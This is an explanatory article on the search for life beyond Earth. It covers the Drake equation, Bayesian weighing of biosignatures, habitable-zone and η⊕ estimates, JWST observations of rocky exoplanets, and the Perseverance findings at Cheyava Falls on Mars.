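# Signs of life and signs of intelligence beyond Earth: what the evidence shows and what it implies about how rare intelligent life is

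## What each kind of sign can show

Earth is the only place known to have life. Direct searches for advanced life elsewhere have found no evidence in more than six decades, according to an abstract on Astrobiology.com's *SETI & Technosignatures* page. There are some hints of life beyond Earth, but scientists dispute all of them. *Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025) mentions possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite, phosphine gas on Venus and a possible biological gas on the distant planet K2-18 b.

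By 2025 astronomers had confirmed more than 6,000 exoplanets, planets orbiting other stars, which gives them many places to look for life. According to NASA's *Are we alone?*, dozens of these are roughly Earth-sized and lie in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which water could stay liquid on a planet's surface. Some claims have gone much further than this kind of evidence supports. When astronomers announced the discovery of Gliese 581g in 2010, the lead author told the press that "the chances of life on this planet are 100 percent". In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, Kipping and Wright (2023) compare that remark with an eighteenth-century astronomer's near certainty that the Moon had inhabitants.

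### Five claims that run together

At least five different claims hide in talk of "life out there":

1. The planet is habitable: it could support some known kind of life.
2. The planet is inhabited: something does live there.
3. It has complex life, such as plants and animals.
4. It has life that is sentient (capable of felt experience, such as pain) or intelligent (able to solve problems flexibly).
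5. It has technology that someone could detect across interstellar distances.

Each claim requires something to have happened that the previous claim does not guarantee. A habitable planet, for example, may never have had life. Rovers have established that ancient Mars had the right chemicals, a source of energy and water that probably lasted for millions of years, but NASA's *Life, Here and Beyond* lists whether life ever began there as an unanswered question.

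Evidence for one claim raises the probability of the next, but that probability often remains very small. Suppose, for illustration, that one habitable planet in a thousand has life and that one inhabited planet in a million has technology. Before anyone looks for life on a particular habitable planet, the chance of technology there is one in a billion. If astronomers prove that the planet has microbes, the chance rises a thousandfold, to one in a million.

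In 1990 the *Galileo* probe flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter, and Carl Sagan and colleagues examined its data for signs of life as if they knew nothing about the planet. They found oxygen, ozone and methane in the atmosphere, photosynthetic pigments, and radio signals. *Detecting 3D vegetation structure with the Galileo space probe* (2016) points out that single-celled organisms can account for the oxygen and the pigments, so those findings do not establish that Earth has forests or animals. The radio signals were narrow-band emissions between 4 and 5 megahertz, isolated in both frequency and time. *Earth as an Exoplanet* (2018) describes them as the least ambiguous evidence of life in the dataset.

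So inferring life from technology is far safer than inferring technology from life. But *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) notes that machines could outlive the organisms that built them, or spread to worlds that never had life. An artificial signal would therefore show that life arose somewhere, at some time, but not that the planet sending it has life today.

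### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake turned this chain into arithmetic to give structure to a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, in West Virginia. His equation is

N = R∗ × f_p × n_p × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

where N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are detectable at any given moment. Everything before L gives the rate at which new ones appear, and L is how long each stays detectable. If one appeared every hundred years and each lasted a thousand, there would be about ten at a time.

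| Factor | Meaning | Observations that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Stars formed in the galaxy per year | Surveys of stars |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | Exoplanet surveys |
| n_p | Habitable planets per star that has planets | Exoplanet surveys; studies of climate and atmosphere |
| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | Biosignatures; any second origin of life in the solar system |
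| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | Almost nothing from afar; the history of life on Earth |
| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | Technosignatures, jointly with f_i and L |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | Technosignatures, jointly with f_i and f_c |

A biosignature is an observable feature, such as a gas or a mineral, that life could have produced. It is evidence for life only to the extent that life explains it better than the alternatives do. A technosignature is an observable effect of technology, such as a radio signal, an industrial gas or waste heat.

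Astronomers have reasonably good values for the first three factors in the Drake equation, although Drake set R∗ at one star per year and *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) gives recent estimates from 2 to 16. Disagreement is far greater over f_l, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (Catling, Krissansen-Totton and colleagues, 2017) reports expert opinions on whether an Earth-like planet develops life that range from nearly certain to vanishingly improbable. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (DeMarines, 2026) describes f_i, the fraction of those living planets that develop intelligence, as the least constrained biological factor, partly because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence from physical traces. Multiplying single best guesses for such factors hides most of the uncertainty in the answer.

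The last column of the table also helps in interpreting a failed search. If radio astronomers detect no signals, intelligent life may be rare, or it may be common but seldom build transmitters, or it may build them and soon stop using them. That result limits the product of f_i, f_c and L but barely constrains each factor on its own. Biosignature surveys have a milder version of this problem, because they can count only planets with detectable life now, whereas f_l is the fraction of habitable planets where life ever began.

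Wright and colleagues split the equation in two, one version for planets with detectable biosignatures and one for planets with detectable technosignatures. The astronomical factors and f_l appear in both and cancel when one divides the second by the first, which leaves

N(tech) / N(bio) = f_t × (L_t / L_b)

Here f_t is f_i and f_c combined, L_t is how long technosignatures last and L_b is how long biosignatures last. Most people have the intuition that microbes must vastly outnumber civilisations, which amounts to assuming that f_t and L_t / L_b are both small. Researchers don't have to study the factors in order, though. As Vidal and colleagues observe, they can look for alien technology before finishing the statistics of planets or understanding alien evolution.

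### How far a sign should move an estimate

The standard measure of how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another is the Bayes factor: how many times more probable the observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. To use it, start with the odds before the observation (the prior odds) and multiply:

odds after = Bayes factor × odds before

Suppose a gas appears on half of all inhabited planets and on 5% of lifeless ones. The gas is ten times more likely on an inhabited planet, so detecting it has a Bayes factor of 10. Suppose also that one in a thousand planets of the relevant type has life. A survey of 100,000 such planets would cover 100 inhabited ones, 50 of them with the gas, and 99,900 lifeless ones, 4,995 of them with the gas. Of the 5,045 detections, 50, or about 1%, would come from inhabited planets.

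Kipping and Wright adopt a common scale on which a Bayes factor of 10, which multiplies the odds of life by ten, counts as "strong evidence". But they say this threshold suits an experimenter with no prior preference between the hypotheses. With even prior odds, a gas with that Bayes factor would make life 91% probable. Catling and colleagues give a similar example, in which an oxygen-rich atmosphere has a probability of 0.8 on a living planet and 0.25 on a dead one. From even odds, they calculate a 76% probability of life. From a prior probability of one in a thousand, the same numbers give about 0.3%. They warn that if life is very rare, false identifications are mathematically expected, even from data that look good.

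The planet's orbit also belongs in this calculation, as part of the prior. *Comparative biosignatures with systemic retrievals* (2025) treats being in the habitable zone as a reason to start with a higher probability of life before looking at any spectrum. Someone who has already raised the prior for this reason cannot count the temperate orbit again as evidence that life produced the gas.

A second sign can strengthen the case. If two gases each have a Bayes factor of 10 and their non-biological causes are unrelated, the factors multiply to 100, and the probability of life on the one-in-a-thousand planet rises to about 9%. But their causes may be related, since a single volcanic or photochemical process might well make both gases. In the treatment by Arthur and colleagues, the strength of the added evidence therefore depends on how often the second gas turns up on lifeless planets that already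 have the first.

The other way is to look for a sign that hardly any natural processes could produce. Arthur and colleagues imagine a radio signal that encodes the first 100 binary digits of π. Nobody knows a natural process that would do that, so a single detection would be overwhelming evidence. But such a search misses every living planet that transmits nothing. Oxygen has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is plausibly common wherever there is complex life, but it can be a false positive, a sign that looks like life but has another cause.

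Kipping and Wright point out that an undiscovered natural process might be responsible for an observation, a possibility that no telescope can eliminate. They show that an observer can reach odds of 10 to 1 in favour of aliens only if the prior probability of such a process is below 1 in 11. For odds of 1,000 to 1, it must be below about 1 in 1,000. Because the probability of undiscovered chemistry is hard to estimate, they recommend signs in areas where scientists already understand the natural possibilities nearly completely.

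Failing to detect a sign of life or intelligence is usually weak evidence that the sign is absent. Kipping and Wright calculate that if every possible fraction of planets with the sign is equally likely at the outset, one null result from a perfect experiment only halves the odds that the sign exists at all, and nine null results reduce them by a factor of 10. Null results from real, imperfect experiments are weaker evidence, and failing to find a gas is evidence only against life that makes that gas.

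### Why Earth is a biased sample

The existence of life on Earth is little evidence of how often life begins on habitable planets. Whether it begins on half of them or on one in a trillion, everyone who wonders about the matter will live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers have evolved.

The effect undercuts some natural-looking estimates. Catling and colleagues suggest a prior of 0.5 that an Earth-like planet has life, because the Sun's habitable zone currently holds two rocky planets, Earth and Mars, and one of them has life. They offer this as a rough starting point and admit it is easy to criticise. Earth was bound to be in that sample because we live on it. We could be here whether or not Mars had life, but we do not know whether it does.

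The same bias affects what we can infer from life's early appearance on Earth, by around 3.7 billion years ago. As *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) explains, the brightening Sun will probably destroy Earth's biosphere in about 0.9 billion years. If evolution always needs some 3.7 billion years to get from the first cells to something like us, then life had to begin by 2.8 billion years ago for us to evolve in time. An early start is then much less surprising, and so weaker evidence that life starts easily. The date may still be informative, but anyone using it has to correct for the bias first.

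### Earth's timeline from afar

According to DeMarines, astronomers around another star could have detected life on Earth about 3.5 billion years ago from the methane that microbes added to the atmosphere. Oxygen followed about 2.4 billion years ago. Abundant multicellular life has existed for roughly 500 million years, and radio signals strong enough to notice from nearby stars have existed for about 100 years.

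If those astronomers had looked once, at a random date in the 3.5 billion years, the chance that Earth had abundant multicellular life at the time would have been about one in seven. The chance that it had radio would have been 100 years out of 3.5 billion, or about 3 in 100 million. They could not have seen the nervous systems, tools and languages that came before radio, whatever traces these left on the ground.

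The start date is debatable. Arthur and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth's spectrum has shown features consistent with life for only about 2 billion years, which would raise the figure for radio from 3 to 5 in 100 million. The best gas to look for also changes with the date. Methane is very difficult to detect at today's concentrations and may have been easier to detect in the Archean, the eon that ended 2.5 billion years ago, according to *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*. The figure for radio is only the chance that there was any radio to find. Detecting it would also take a sensitive receiver pointed at Earth from within about a hundred light years, the farthest the signals have had time to travel.

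This figure is L_t / L_b in the ratio that Wright and colleagues derive. If every biosphere followed Earth's course up to the present, engineers included, and then went silent, there would still be about 35 million planets with detectable microbes for each one with detectable radio.

But "went silent" is an assumption that Earth's past cannot support. People began asking about L_t almost as soon as they had radio, so they were bound to find that radio was recent. The hundred years is how long the technological phase has lasted so far. If Earth kept transmitting until its biosphere failed 0.9 billion years from now, radio would fill about a fifth of the planet's detectable history, and the 3 in 100 million would become 1 in 5. Wright and colleagues argue that L_t for other species probably varies widely, and that a few very long-lived cases could dominate the average. Technology can also spread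 to other planets. They count one planet in the solar system with an obvious biosignature and four with potentially detectable technology, because working probes also orbit or sit on Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The transmitters there are very weak, but no biosphere had to evolve on those planets first.

The microbial part of the timeline may be just as unrepresentative. *The Long-term Persistence Of Microbial Biospheres Introduces A Temporal Bias* (2026), a preprint on extending the Drake equation to life in general, separates how common biospheres are from how long they last and how easy they are to detect. Its test case is Proxima Centauri b, which orbits the star nearest the Sun. If that planet is habitable and life began there, microbes could persist for a very long time while producing gases too faint or intermittent for a distant telescope to detect.

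## What makes a planet habitable, and for what kind of life

Astronomers can't test from light years away whether a planet could support life, so they start with two things they can often measure, its size and the starlight that reaches it, and ask whether water could stay liquid on its surface.

### The habitable zone

The starlight that reaches a planet depends on the star's luminosity L and the planet's distance d:

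S = L / d²

If L is in units of the Sun's luminosity and d is in astronomical units (au, the distance from Earth to the Sun), S is in multiples of the sunlight Earth receives. A planet that absorbed all of this light and spread the heat evenly would settle at about 279 × S^(1/4) kelvin. For Earth that gives 279 K, or 6 °C, but Earth reflects about 30% of its sunlight, which lowers the figure to −18 °C. The real average is about 15 °C because greenhouse gases trap heat. Without them Earth would have no liquid water on its surface (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025, *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*).

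Any definition of a habitable zone assumes a particular atmosphere, usually an Earth-like one. Near the inner edge, heat evaporates water, and the vapour traps more heat. Ultraviolet light splits vapour that rises high enough, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Towards the outer edge, active volcanoes help protect a planet from freezing. Reactions between rain and rock remove carbon dioxide more slowly in the cold, while volcanoes keep supplying it, so the gas builds up and warms the surface. The outer limit is the distance beyond which even the strongest carbon dioxide greenhouse effect cannot keep water liquid.

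Climate models disagree about where these limits fall. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) traces how estimates for the Sun have changed. A 1993 model put the habitable zone between 0.95 and 1.37 au, and a 2013 revision moved it to between 0.99 and 1.70 au, which brought Mars, at 1.52 au, inside it. More optimistic estimates move the inner edge closer to the Sun, assuming that Venus once had surface water, and the outer edge farther away, because early Mars seems to have had some. The zone also moves outward as a star ages and brightens.

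A dim star's habitable zone is close to the star. LHS 1140, a red dwarf about 49 light years away, has 0.38% of the Sun's luminosity, so a planet there would need to orbit at 0.06 au to receive as much light as Earth does.

### How many rocky planets orbit there

Astronomers write η⊕ ("eta-Earth") for the average number of rocky planets a Sun-like star has in its habitable zone. A star with two such planets counts twice, so η⊕ can be higher than the share of stars that have at least one. It is close to the product of f_p and n_p in the Drake equation, but a planet counts towards η⊕ because of its size and orbit, whether or not it is actually habitable.

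The best data come from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that watched more than 150,000 stars from 2009 to 2013 for transits, the slight dimming when a planet crosses in front of its star. According to Fernandes and colleagues, the Kepler team's final estimate was 0.37 to 0.60 planets per star for a conservative habitable zone and 0.58 to 0.88 for an optimistic one. The two ends of each range come from opposite assumptions about how many planets on long orbits the search missed. Including statistical errors widens the conservative range to roughly 0.16 to 1.5. Published estimates range from under 1% to 50% or more, according to *Modelling the Milky Way's exoplanet population based on cosmological galaxy simulations* (2025).

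NASA designed Kepler to measure this number, and Bryson and colleagues explain why it fell just short. The team required three transits before counting a planet, and Kepler watched its field for 1,420 days, so it could not detect planets with orbits longer than 710 days. Most Sun-like stars also flicker more than the Sun does, so detecting small planets took more transits than planned. Then a second pointing wheel failed in 2013, which ended Kepler's continuous observation of the field. Heat-sensitive electronics also produced false dips in brightness that repeated every 372.5 days, the period of the telescope's own orbit and close to an Earth year. When researchers first corrected fully for false detections, the estimated number of small planets on long orbits fell by about half.

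This leaves very few reliable detections of Earth-sized planets in the zone. Researchers therefore extrapolate from larger planets to smaller ones and from short orbits to long ones, without knowing the right formula for either. Adding or removing a single candidate can change the answer by a factor of two or three. The definition can matter as much. In one analysis that Fernandes and colleagues cite, lowering the minimum size from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled η⊕. Some evidence also suggests that the compact planetary systems Kepler often found thin out beyond orbits of 100 to 300 days. If so, the pattern of the inner planets is a poor guide to the zone. However, unseen companion stars make planets look smaller and surveys look more sensitive than they are, and correcting for them may raise η⊕ by 20 to 45%.

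A few tenths of a planet per star is a reasonable working estimate, though it could easily be off by a factor of several. *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that, as of November 2026, astronomers had not yet found a true Earth analogue around a Sun-like star.

### What the Webb telescope has found

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) can study rocky planets around red dwarfs, which are small, dim and make up most of the galaxy's stars, because a planet blocks a larger share of a small star's light. It cannot study the air of an Earth twin around a Sun-like star.

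One method uses eclipses. When the planet passes behind its star, the combined light drops by the amount the planet's day side was giving off. Planets this close to a star normally keep the same face towards it. Bare rock radiates the heat straight back from the day side, while a thick atmosphere carries some of it round to the night side. Kreidberg and Stevenson (2025), in *A first look at rocky exoplanets with JWST*, give the relation

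T_day = (4f)^(1/4) × T_eq

where T_eq is the temperature the planet would have if its heat were spread evenly. The factor f is 2/3 for bare rock and 1/4 when the air spreads the heat completely, so a bare day side is about 28% hotter. For a planet like GJ 1132 b, with a T_eq of 580 K, that is a difference between roughly 740 K and 580 K.

In one review, the measured day sides of rocky planets averaged 95% of the highest temperature that perfectly black rock could reach. If there are no clouds, that generally rules out atmospheres thicker than about 10 bar (ten times Earth's surface pressure). *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026) reports tighter limits for GJ 1132 b, which exclude atmospheres of about 1 bar or more in most scenarios. This August 2026 review also reports that nobody has definitively detected an atmosphere on a rocky planet too cool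 to have a molten surface. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) reports that LHS 1140 c looks like dark bare rock and that TRAPPIST-1 b probably is too. Eclipse measurements of TRAPPIST-1 c rule out a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere but not a thin one.

The planets with the clearest results are too hot to be in the habitable zone. LHS 1140 c receives about five times as much starlight as Earth, and GJ 1132 b nearly twenty times. These results therefore don't settle whether planets within the zone have atmospheres. The hot planets were good targets because they are bright, but they are also the most likely to have lost their air. A 500-hour JWST programme called Rocky Worlds is now concentrating on cooler planets.

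### Starspots and two ambiguous planets

For planets in the habitable zone, most of the evidence so far comes from transits. During a transit, some starlight passes through the planet's atmosphere, if it has one, so the planet looks slightly larger at wavelengths that the gases absorb. A flat spectrum is weak evidence that a planet has no atmosphere, because high clouds or a compact, heavy atmosphere would also flatten it. Kreidberg and Stevenson wrote in 2025 that no published spectrum of a rocky planet was precise enough to show the features of a nitrogen-rich atmosphere like Earth's.

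Starspots can also distort measurements of a planet's atmosphere. Astronomers work out how much light the planet blocks by comparing the star's brightness during the transit with its brightness just before. This assumes that the strip of star behind the planet is typical of the whole disc. If dark spots lie outside the strip, the planet covers a brighter than average part of the star and seems too large, by an amount that changes with wavelength. Spots on red dwarfs are cool enough to contain water vapour, so their effect can look like water in the planet's air. These false features can reach 400 parts per million for an Earth-like planet orbiting a red dwarf, according to Glidden, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Impact Parameter to Mitigate the Transit Light Source Effect*.

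The hint of an atmosphere on GJ 1132 b depends on which observations are included. JWST data alone slightly favoured water vapour. Senobar and Ataiee (2026), in *Atmospheric Retrieval of Combined JWST, HST, and Ground-Based Observations*, added measurements at shorter wavelengths, which shifted the slight preference to ammonia. That preference weakened when they left out one suspect observation, and they concluded that bare rock explains the data best.

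TRAPPIST-1 e is the most Earth-like target within reach of current telescopes. It is close to Earth in size and well inside its star's habitable zone. JWST observed four of its transits in 2023, one of them during a large flare. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (Glidden, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports no strong evidence for or against an atmosphere in these observations. The data rule out a hydrogen-rich atmosphere and weakly disfavour some atmospheres rich in carbon dioxide. Bare rock and a nitrogen-rich atmosphere with traces of carbon dioxide and methane both fit adequately, though neither explains every feature in the data.

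A follow-up programme uses TRAPPIST-1 b to correct for the star's effect on TRAPPIST-1 e's spectrum. Planet b is probably airless, so any features in its spectrum should come from the star. If both planets cross the star within eight hours of each other, dividing one spectrum by the other should remove most of the contamination. Allen, Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program*, calculated that 15 such pairs would reveal an Earth-like atmosphere with a Bayes factor of about 150 or more, if the correction works. In the first three pairs, flares sometimes changed the star between the two crossings. The cleanest pair moved the result towards a flat spectrum, but one pair out of 15 is weak evidence.

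LHS 1140 b is ambiguous in a different way, because astronomers do not know what sort of planet it is. It has 5.6 times Earth's mass and 1.73 times its radius, and receives 42% as much starlight as Earth. Its density is slightly too low for bare rock. It could be a water world, 9 to 19% water by mass, or a small relative of Neptune with a hydrogen envelope, though JWST spectra are evidence against the hydrogen. In *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet*, Cherubim, Vissapragada and colleagues (2026) interpret a signal recorded by a telescope in Chile in September 2024 as helium streaming off the planet. If they are right, this was the first detection of its atmosphere. They did not see the signal again in 2025 and proposed that the escape varies.

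Bennett, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits*, then checked four transits observed between 2023 and 2026. Each observation was sensitive enough to show the reported signal, but none did. The researchers think the earlier detection may be spurious. They cannot rule out helium that appears in half of transits or fewer, since a signal present half the time would be absent from all four about one time in sixteen. The planet may still have an atmosphere of some other composition.

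### Why a planet in the zone may be airless

The Moon receives as much sunlight as Earth but has essentially no atmosphere, because its gravity is too weak to hold one. Without air pressure, liquid water cannot last on a surface at any temperature. Whether a planet keeps its air depends mainly on how fast gas must move to escape and on how much X-ray and ultraviolet radiation has heated its upper atmosphere. On a graph of these two quantities, a rough line called the "cosmic shoreline" separates the solar system's worlds that have air from those that don't. Nobody knows whether the same line applies to planets around other stars.

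A young red dwarf is brighter than it will be later, and this bright phase can last a very long time. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) puts it at 1 to 3 billion years for LHS 1140. A planet now at the right distance for liquid water may have been hot enough during that phase to lose its oceans. Small red dwarfs also emit strong ultraviolet radiation for billions of years, and their stellar winds can strip gas from nearby planets.

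None of this proves that such planets end up airless. Volcanoes or comets can replace lost gas, carbon dioxide can cool the upper atmosphere and slow its escape, and some planets may have started with far more water and gas than Earth. Glidden, Ranjan and colleagues cite models in which TRAPPIST-1 e keeps an atmosphere. But if most of these planets did lose their air, the galaxy would have far fewer habitable planets, since red dwarfs are the most common stars.

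### Oceans under ice

The habitable zone also leaves out places where microbes could live. Microbes need liquid water, a source of energy and suitable chemistry, and some live without sunlight or oxygen. Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, gets about 1% of Earth's sunlight, yet it has a salty ocean beneath its ice. Saturn's gravity flexes the moon as it orbits, and the friction produces heat. The Cassini spacecraft flew through a plume of this water and found organic compounds and hydrogen gas. Some microbes on Earth get their energy by combining hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane, so the ocean seems to have an energy source that life is known to use.

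Jupiter's moon Europa probably has a larger ocean, but its energy supply is less certain. It depends on whether hot water circulates through the sea floor, or whether reactive chemicals that radiation makes on the surface can get down through the ice.

The solar system therefore has one world with oceans on its surface and several that probably have oceans under ice. If other systems are similar, most places where microbes could live may be outside any habitable zone. Transit surveys do not count these places, and an ocean sealed under kilometres of ice would have little effect on any atmosphere a distant telescope could examine.

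### What animals and engineers need

Large, active animals need more energy, and burning sugar with oxygen gives a cell roughly fifteen times as much usable energy as fermenting it does. *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021) describes oxygen as the only powerful oxidant stable enough to build up in a planet's air, and treats it as a necessary condition for intelligent species. On Earth, oxygen took billions of years to build up.

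The same paper also puts the carbon dioxide limit for animals at about 50,000 parts per million, or 5% of air like Earth's. A planet near the outer edge of the habitable zone would need several bars of carbon dioxide to stay unfrozen, around a hundred times that limit. Part of the zone may therefore suit microbes but be lethal to anything like an animal. The paper leaves open the possibility that animals that evolved there could tolerate more.

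*The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) extends the argument to technology. Humans used fire to cook, make pottery, smelt metal and eventually run engines. Fire needs about 18% oxygen to burn in the open air, and Earth's atmosphere today has 21%. Animals can breathe at much lower levels, so a planet could have intelligent animals that never light a fire and therefore never build anything detectable from space. Balbi and Frank considered other atmospheres and found no gas more likely than oxygen to support fire.

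The main objection to the argument that technology requires fire, and therefore at least 18% oxygen, is that it generalises from the only route to technology anyone has seen. Another species might use volcanic heat, focused sunlight or some chemistry that humans had no reason to try. Fire may therefore not be essential, but a species without it would still have a much harder start. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows what fraction of planets with animals reach 18% oxygen. If nearly all of them do, the oxygen requirement hardly reduces the number where technology could develop.

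Fire also needs dry land. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (2023) suggests that ocean species may lack ready access to the raw materials and free energy needed to build technology, and that they may have less use for planning ahead because they can't see far under water. Europa's ocean could suit microbes very well and still make metalworking nearly impossible.

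In *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics for the evolution of complex life* (2024), Robert Stern and Taras Gerya argue that complex life needs continents, oceans and at least 500 million years of plate tectonics. Moving plates raise mountains, which erode and supply nutrients to the sea. They also repeatedly split and rejoin habitats, which keeps species under pressure to evolve. In their account, Earth switched to modern plate tectonics between about 1 billion and 500 million years ago, shortly before or during the spread of animals. Stern and Gerya estimate that at most 0.003% to 0.2% of habitable planets meet all these conditions.

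Their case depends heavily on that date. Many geologists think plate tectonics began 2.5 billion years ago or earlier, in which case it ran for well over a billion years before animals appeared. Even if Stern and Gerya are right about the timing, one coincidence on one planet cannot show that tectonics was necessary. Multiplying their percentages by a separate penalty for low oxygen would also count part of the same obstacle twice, because they think tectonics helped raise the oxygen level.

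### What a count of habitable planets can support

η⊕ is useful for designing telescopes, since it helps predict how many promising planets a survey will be able to examine. As an estimate of where life could exist, it errs in both directions. It leaves out ice-covered oceans, so it may be far too low for microbes. It includes planets that are airless, dry or short of oxygen, so it is probably too high for animals and higher still for engineers.

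We also can't estimate how many habitable planets have had life without knowing how often life begins, even if such planets are numerous. If there are ten billion and life begins on one in a thousand, ten million have had life. If it begins on one in a trillion, the expected number is 0.01. Even a hundredfold error in η⊕ is small compared with this billionfold difference, and counting more planets would not show which rate is correct.

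## Possible signs of life in the solar system

A second example of life would help show how often life begins. The solar system is the easiest place to look for one, because spacecraft can drill into its rocks and fly through its plumes. Spacecraft and ground-based telescopes have found several possible signs of life there.

### Grading a claim

In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers tested Martian soil for living microbes. One of their three biology experiments gave a positive result and two gave negative ones, and scientists argued over what that meant. "We didn't make progress for decades," James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, told the journalist Jon Kelvey. Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, objected to treating every search as either a discovery or a failure. They proposed the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD)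 scale, whose seven levels Arthur and colleagues set out in full:

| Level | What researchers must establish |
|---|---|
| 1 | They have detected a signal that life can produce |
| 2 | The signal is not contamination |
| 3 | Life could produce the signal in that particular environment |
| 4 | Every known non-biological source is implausible there |
| 5 | A second, independent sign of life is present |
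| 6 | New observations rule out the alternatives that other scientists proposed after the announcement |
| 7 | Follow-up observations find further biological behaviour that the life hypothesis predicted |

At Level 3, the claim is still only that life could be responsible. Claims can also move down the scale, for example if someone later discovers contamination.

Level 4 covers only known non-biological sources, so it cannot exclude the undiscovered natural processes that concern Kipping and Wright. These "unconceived alternatives" are the main objection in *Confidence of Life Detection* (2023), by the philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues. They argue that scientists can trust a list of known sources only if they have explored the possibilities thoroughly, which they have not done for most biosignatures. Vickers and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on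 the probability of life, and recommend the graded language that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for uncertainty.

Surveying more planets may not settle whether a feature is a sign of life. Suppose a flawless survey finds some feature on 30% of planets. Life on all of those planets would explain the result, but so would an unknown non-biological process, with no life anywhere. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) concludes that someone who assumes almost nothing about how common either cause is would need an extraordinarily large number of detections to favour life. If researchers know how often the non-biological process produces the feature, they can still detect life as an excess above that rate, even if the process is common.

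Even on Earth, geologists do not know all the ways that nonliving processes can form patterns in rock that look biological. *Self-assembled versus biological pattern formation in geology* (2026) describes telling such patterns apart from biological ones as an open problem. *Tricks of Nature From the Ancient Earth and Early Mars* gives the example of chemical gardens, mineral growths whose filaments look like the sheaths of iron-loving bacteria. Geologists could also overlook real traces of life, since microbes may have made rocks that don't look biological.

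### The spotted rocks of Bright Angel

The best current candidate for a trace of life beyond Earth is a rock on Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover landed in 2021 in Jezero Crater, which held a lake about 3.5 billion years ago. In 2024 it reached Bright Angel, a mudstone outcrop in the valley of the river that fed the lake. One rock there, Cheyava Falls, has two kinds of unusual marking.

*Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes the "poppy seeds" as dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, and the "leopard spots" as 0.2 to 1 millimetre across, with dark rims and paler centres. Grains that settled with the mud would probably lie in layers. The specks and spots don't, so the researchers think chemical reactions formed them in place after the mud had settled.

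An X-ray instrument on the rover measured the elements in the markings. The specks and dark rims have about three iron atoms for every two of phosphorus, which matches vivianite, an iron phosphate. The pale centres contain iron and sulphur. A similar patch elsewhere on the same block has about three iron atoms for every four of sulphur, which matches greigite, an iron sulphide. The crystals are too small for the rover to determine their structure, so both identifications are based on composition and colour.

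For these minerals to form, iron and sulphur in the mud had to gain electrons. Mars is red because most of the iron on its surface is ferric, the form in rust. Vivianite and greigite both contain ferrous iron, which has one more electron per atom. The sulphur probably began as sulphate and gained eight electrons per atom to become sulphide.

Organic carbon probably supplied the electrons. A laser instrument detected it in three of the mudstones. The one with the strongest carbon signal also had the most vivianite and greigite and was the least red. At a site across the valley, where the mud was reddest, the rover found no organic carbon and the least vivianite and greigite. The other two rocks fell in between. Four rocks are a small sample, but this pattern is what we would expect if carbon drove the reactions. It doesn't show whether microbes were involved, because carbon could have reacted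 without them and left the same pattern.

### Microbes or slow chemistry

Many microbes in oxygen-free mud on Earth get energy by taking electrons from organic matter and passing them to iron or sulphate. Hurowitz and colleagues propose that Martian microbes could have done the same in two stages:

1. Microbes passed electrons to ferric iron. This released ferrous iron into the water, along with phosphate that had been clinging to the grains, and the two combined to form vivianite.
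2. In the middle of the larger spots, the ferric iron ran out before the carbon did. Microbes that use sulphate, which yields less energy, then took over. They produced sulphide, which combined with iron to form greigite.

This would explain why the sulphide is in the centres of the spots and the phosphate is around the edges. However, Scientific American's *Can Labs on Earth Solve the Mystery of Mars's Most Exciting Rock?* notes that microbes would normally prefer iron, so it is unclear why they would have switched to sulphate with ferric iron still available in the rock.

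The first stage could happen without life. Many organic compounds convert ferric iron to ferrous iron at temperatures between 10 and 80 °C. Such compounds can form on Mars without life or arrive in meteorites. It is unknown whether the compounds at Bright Angel could cause this reaction.

The sulphide is much harder to explain without life. Organic matter can turn sulphate into sulphide without microbes, but the reaction is extremely slow below about 150 to 200 °C. To get that hot, the mud would have had to touch hot rock or be buried more than about 5 kilometres deep, and the rover found no clear sign of heating. Volcanic gas could also have supplied the sulphide, but it would have had to travel from a hot source some distance away, and Perseverance had seen no evidence of one in the areas it had explored.

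So the case for microbes depends mostly on the greigite, and on the rock having stayed cool. It also depends on the spots having formed soon after the mud settled, as members of the rover team think they did. If they formed much later, slow chemistry becomes a much better explanation, because a rock 3.5 billion years old has had time for reactions that take millions of years.

Comparisons with Earth are of limited help because microbes live in almost all of its mud. Similar spots occur in muds and old rocks on Earth, often with microbes nearby, but geologists have few natural examples of how lifeless mud changes over millions of years. They also disagree about whether life made some of the spots in Earth's ancient rocks.

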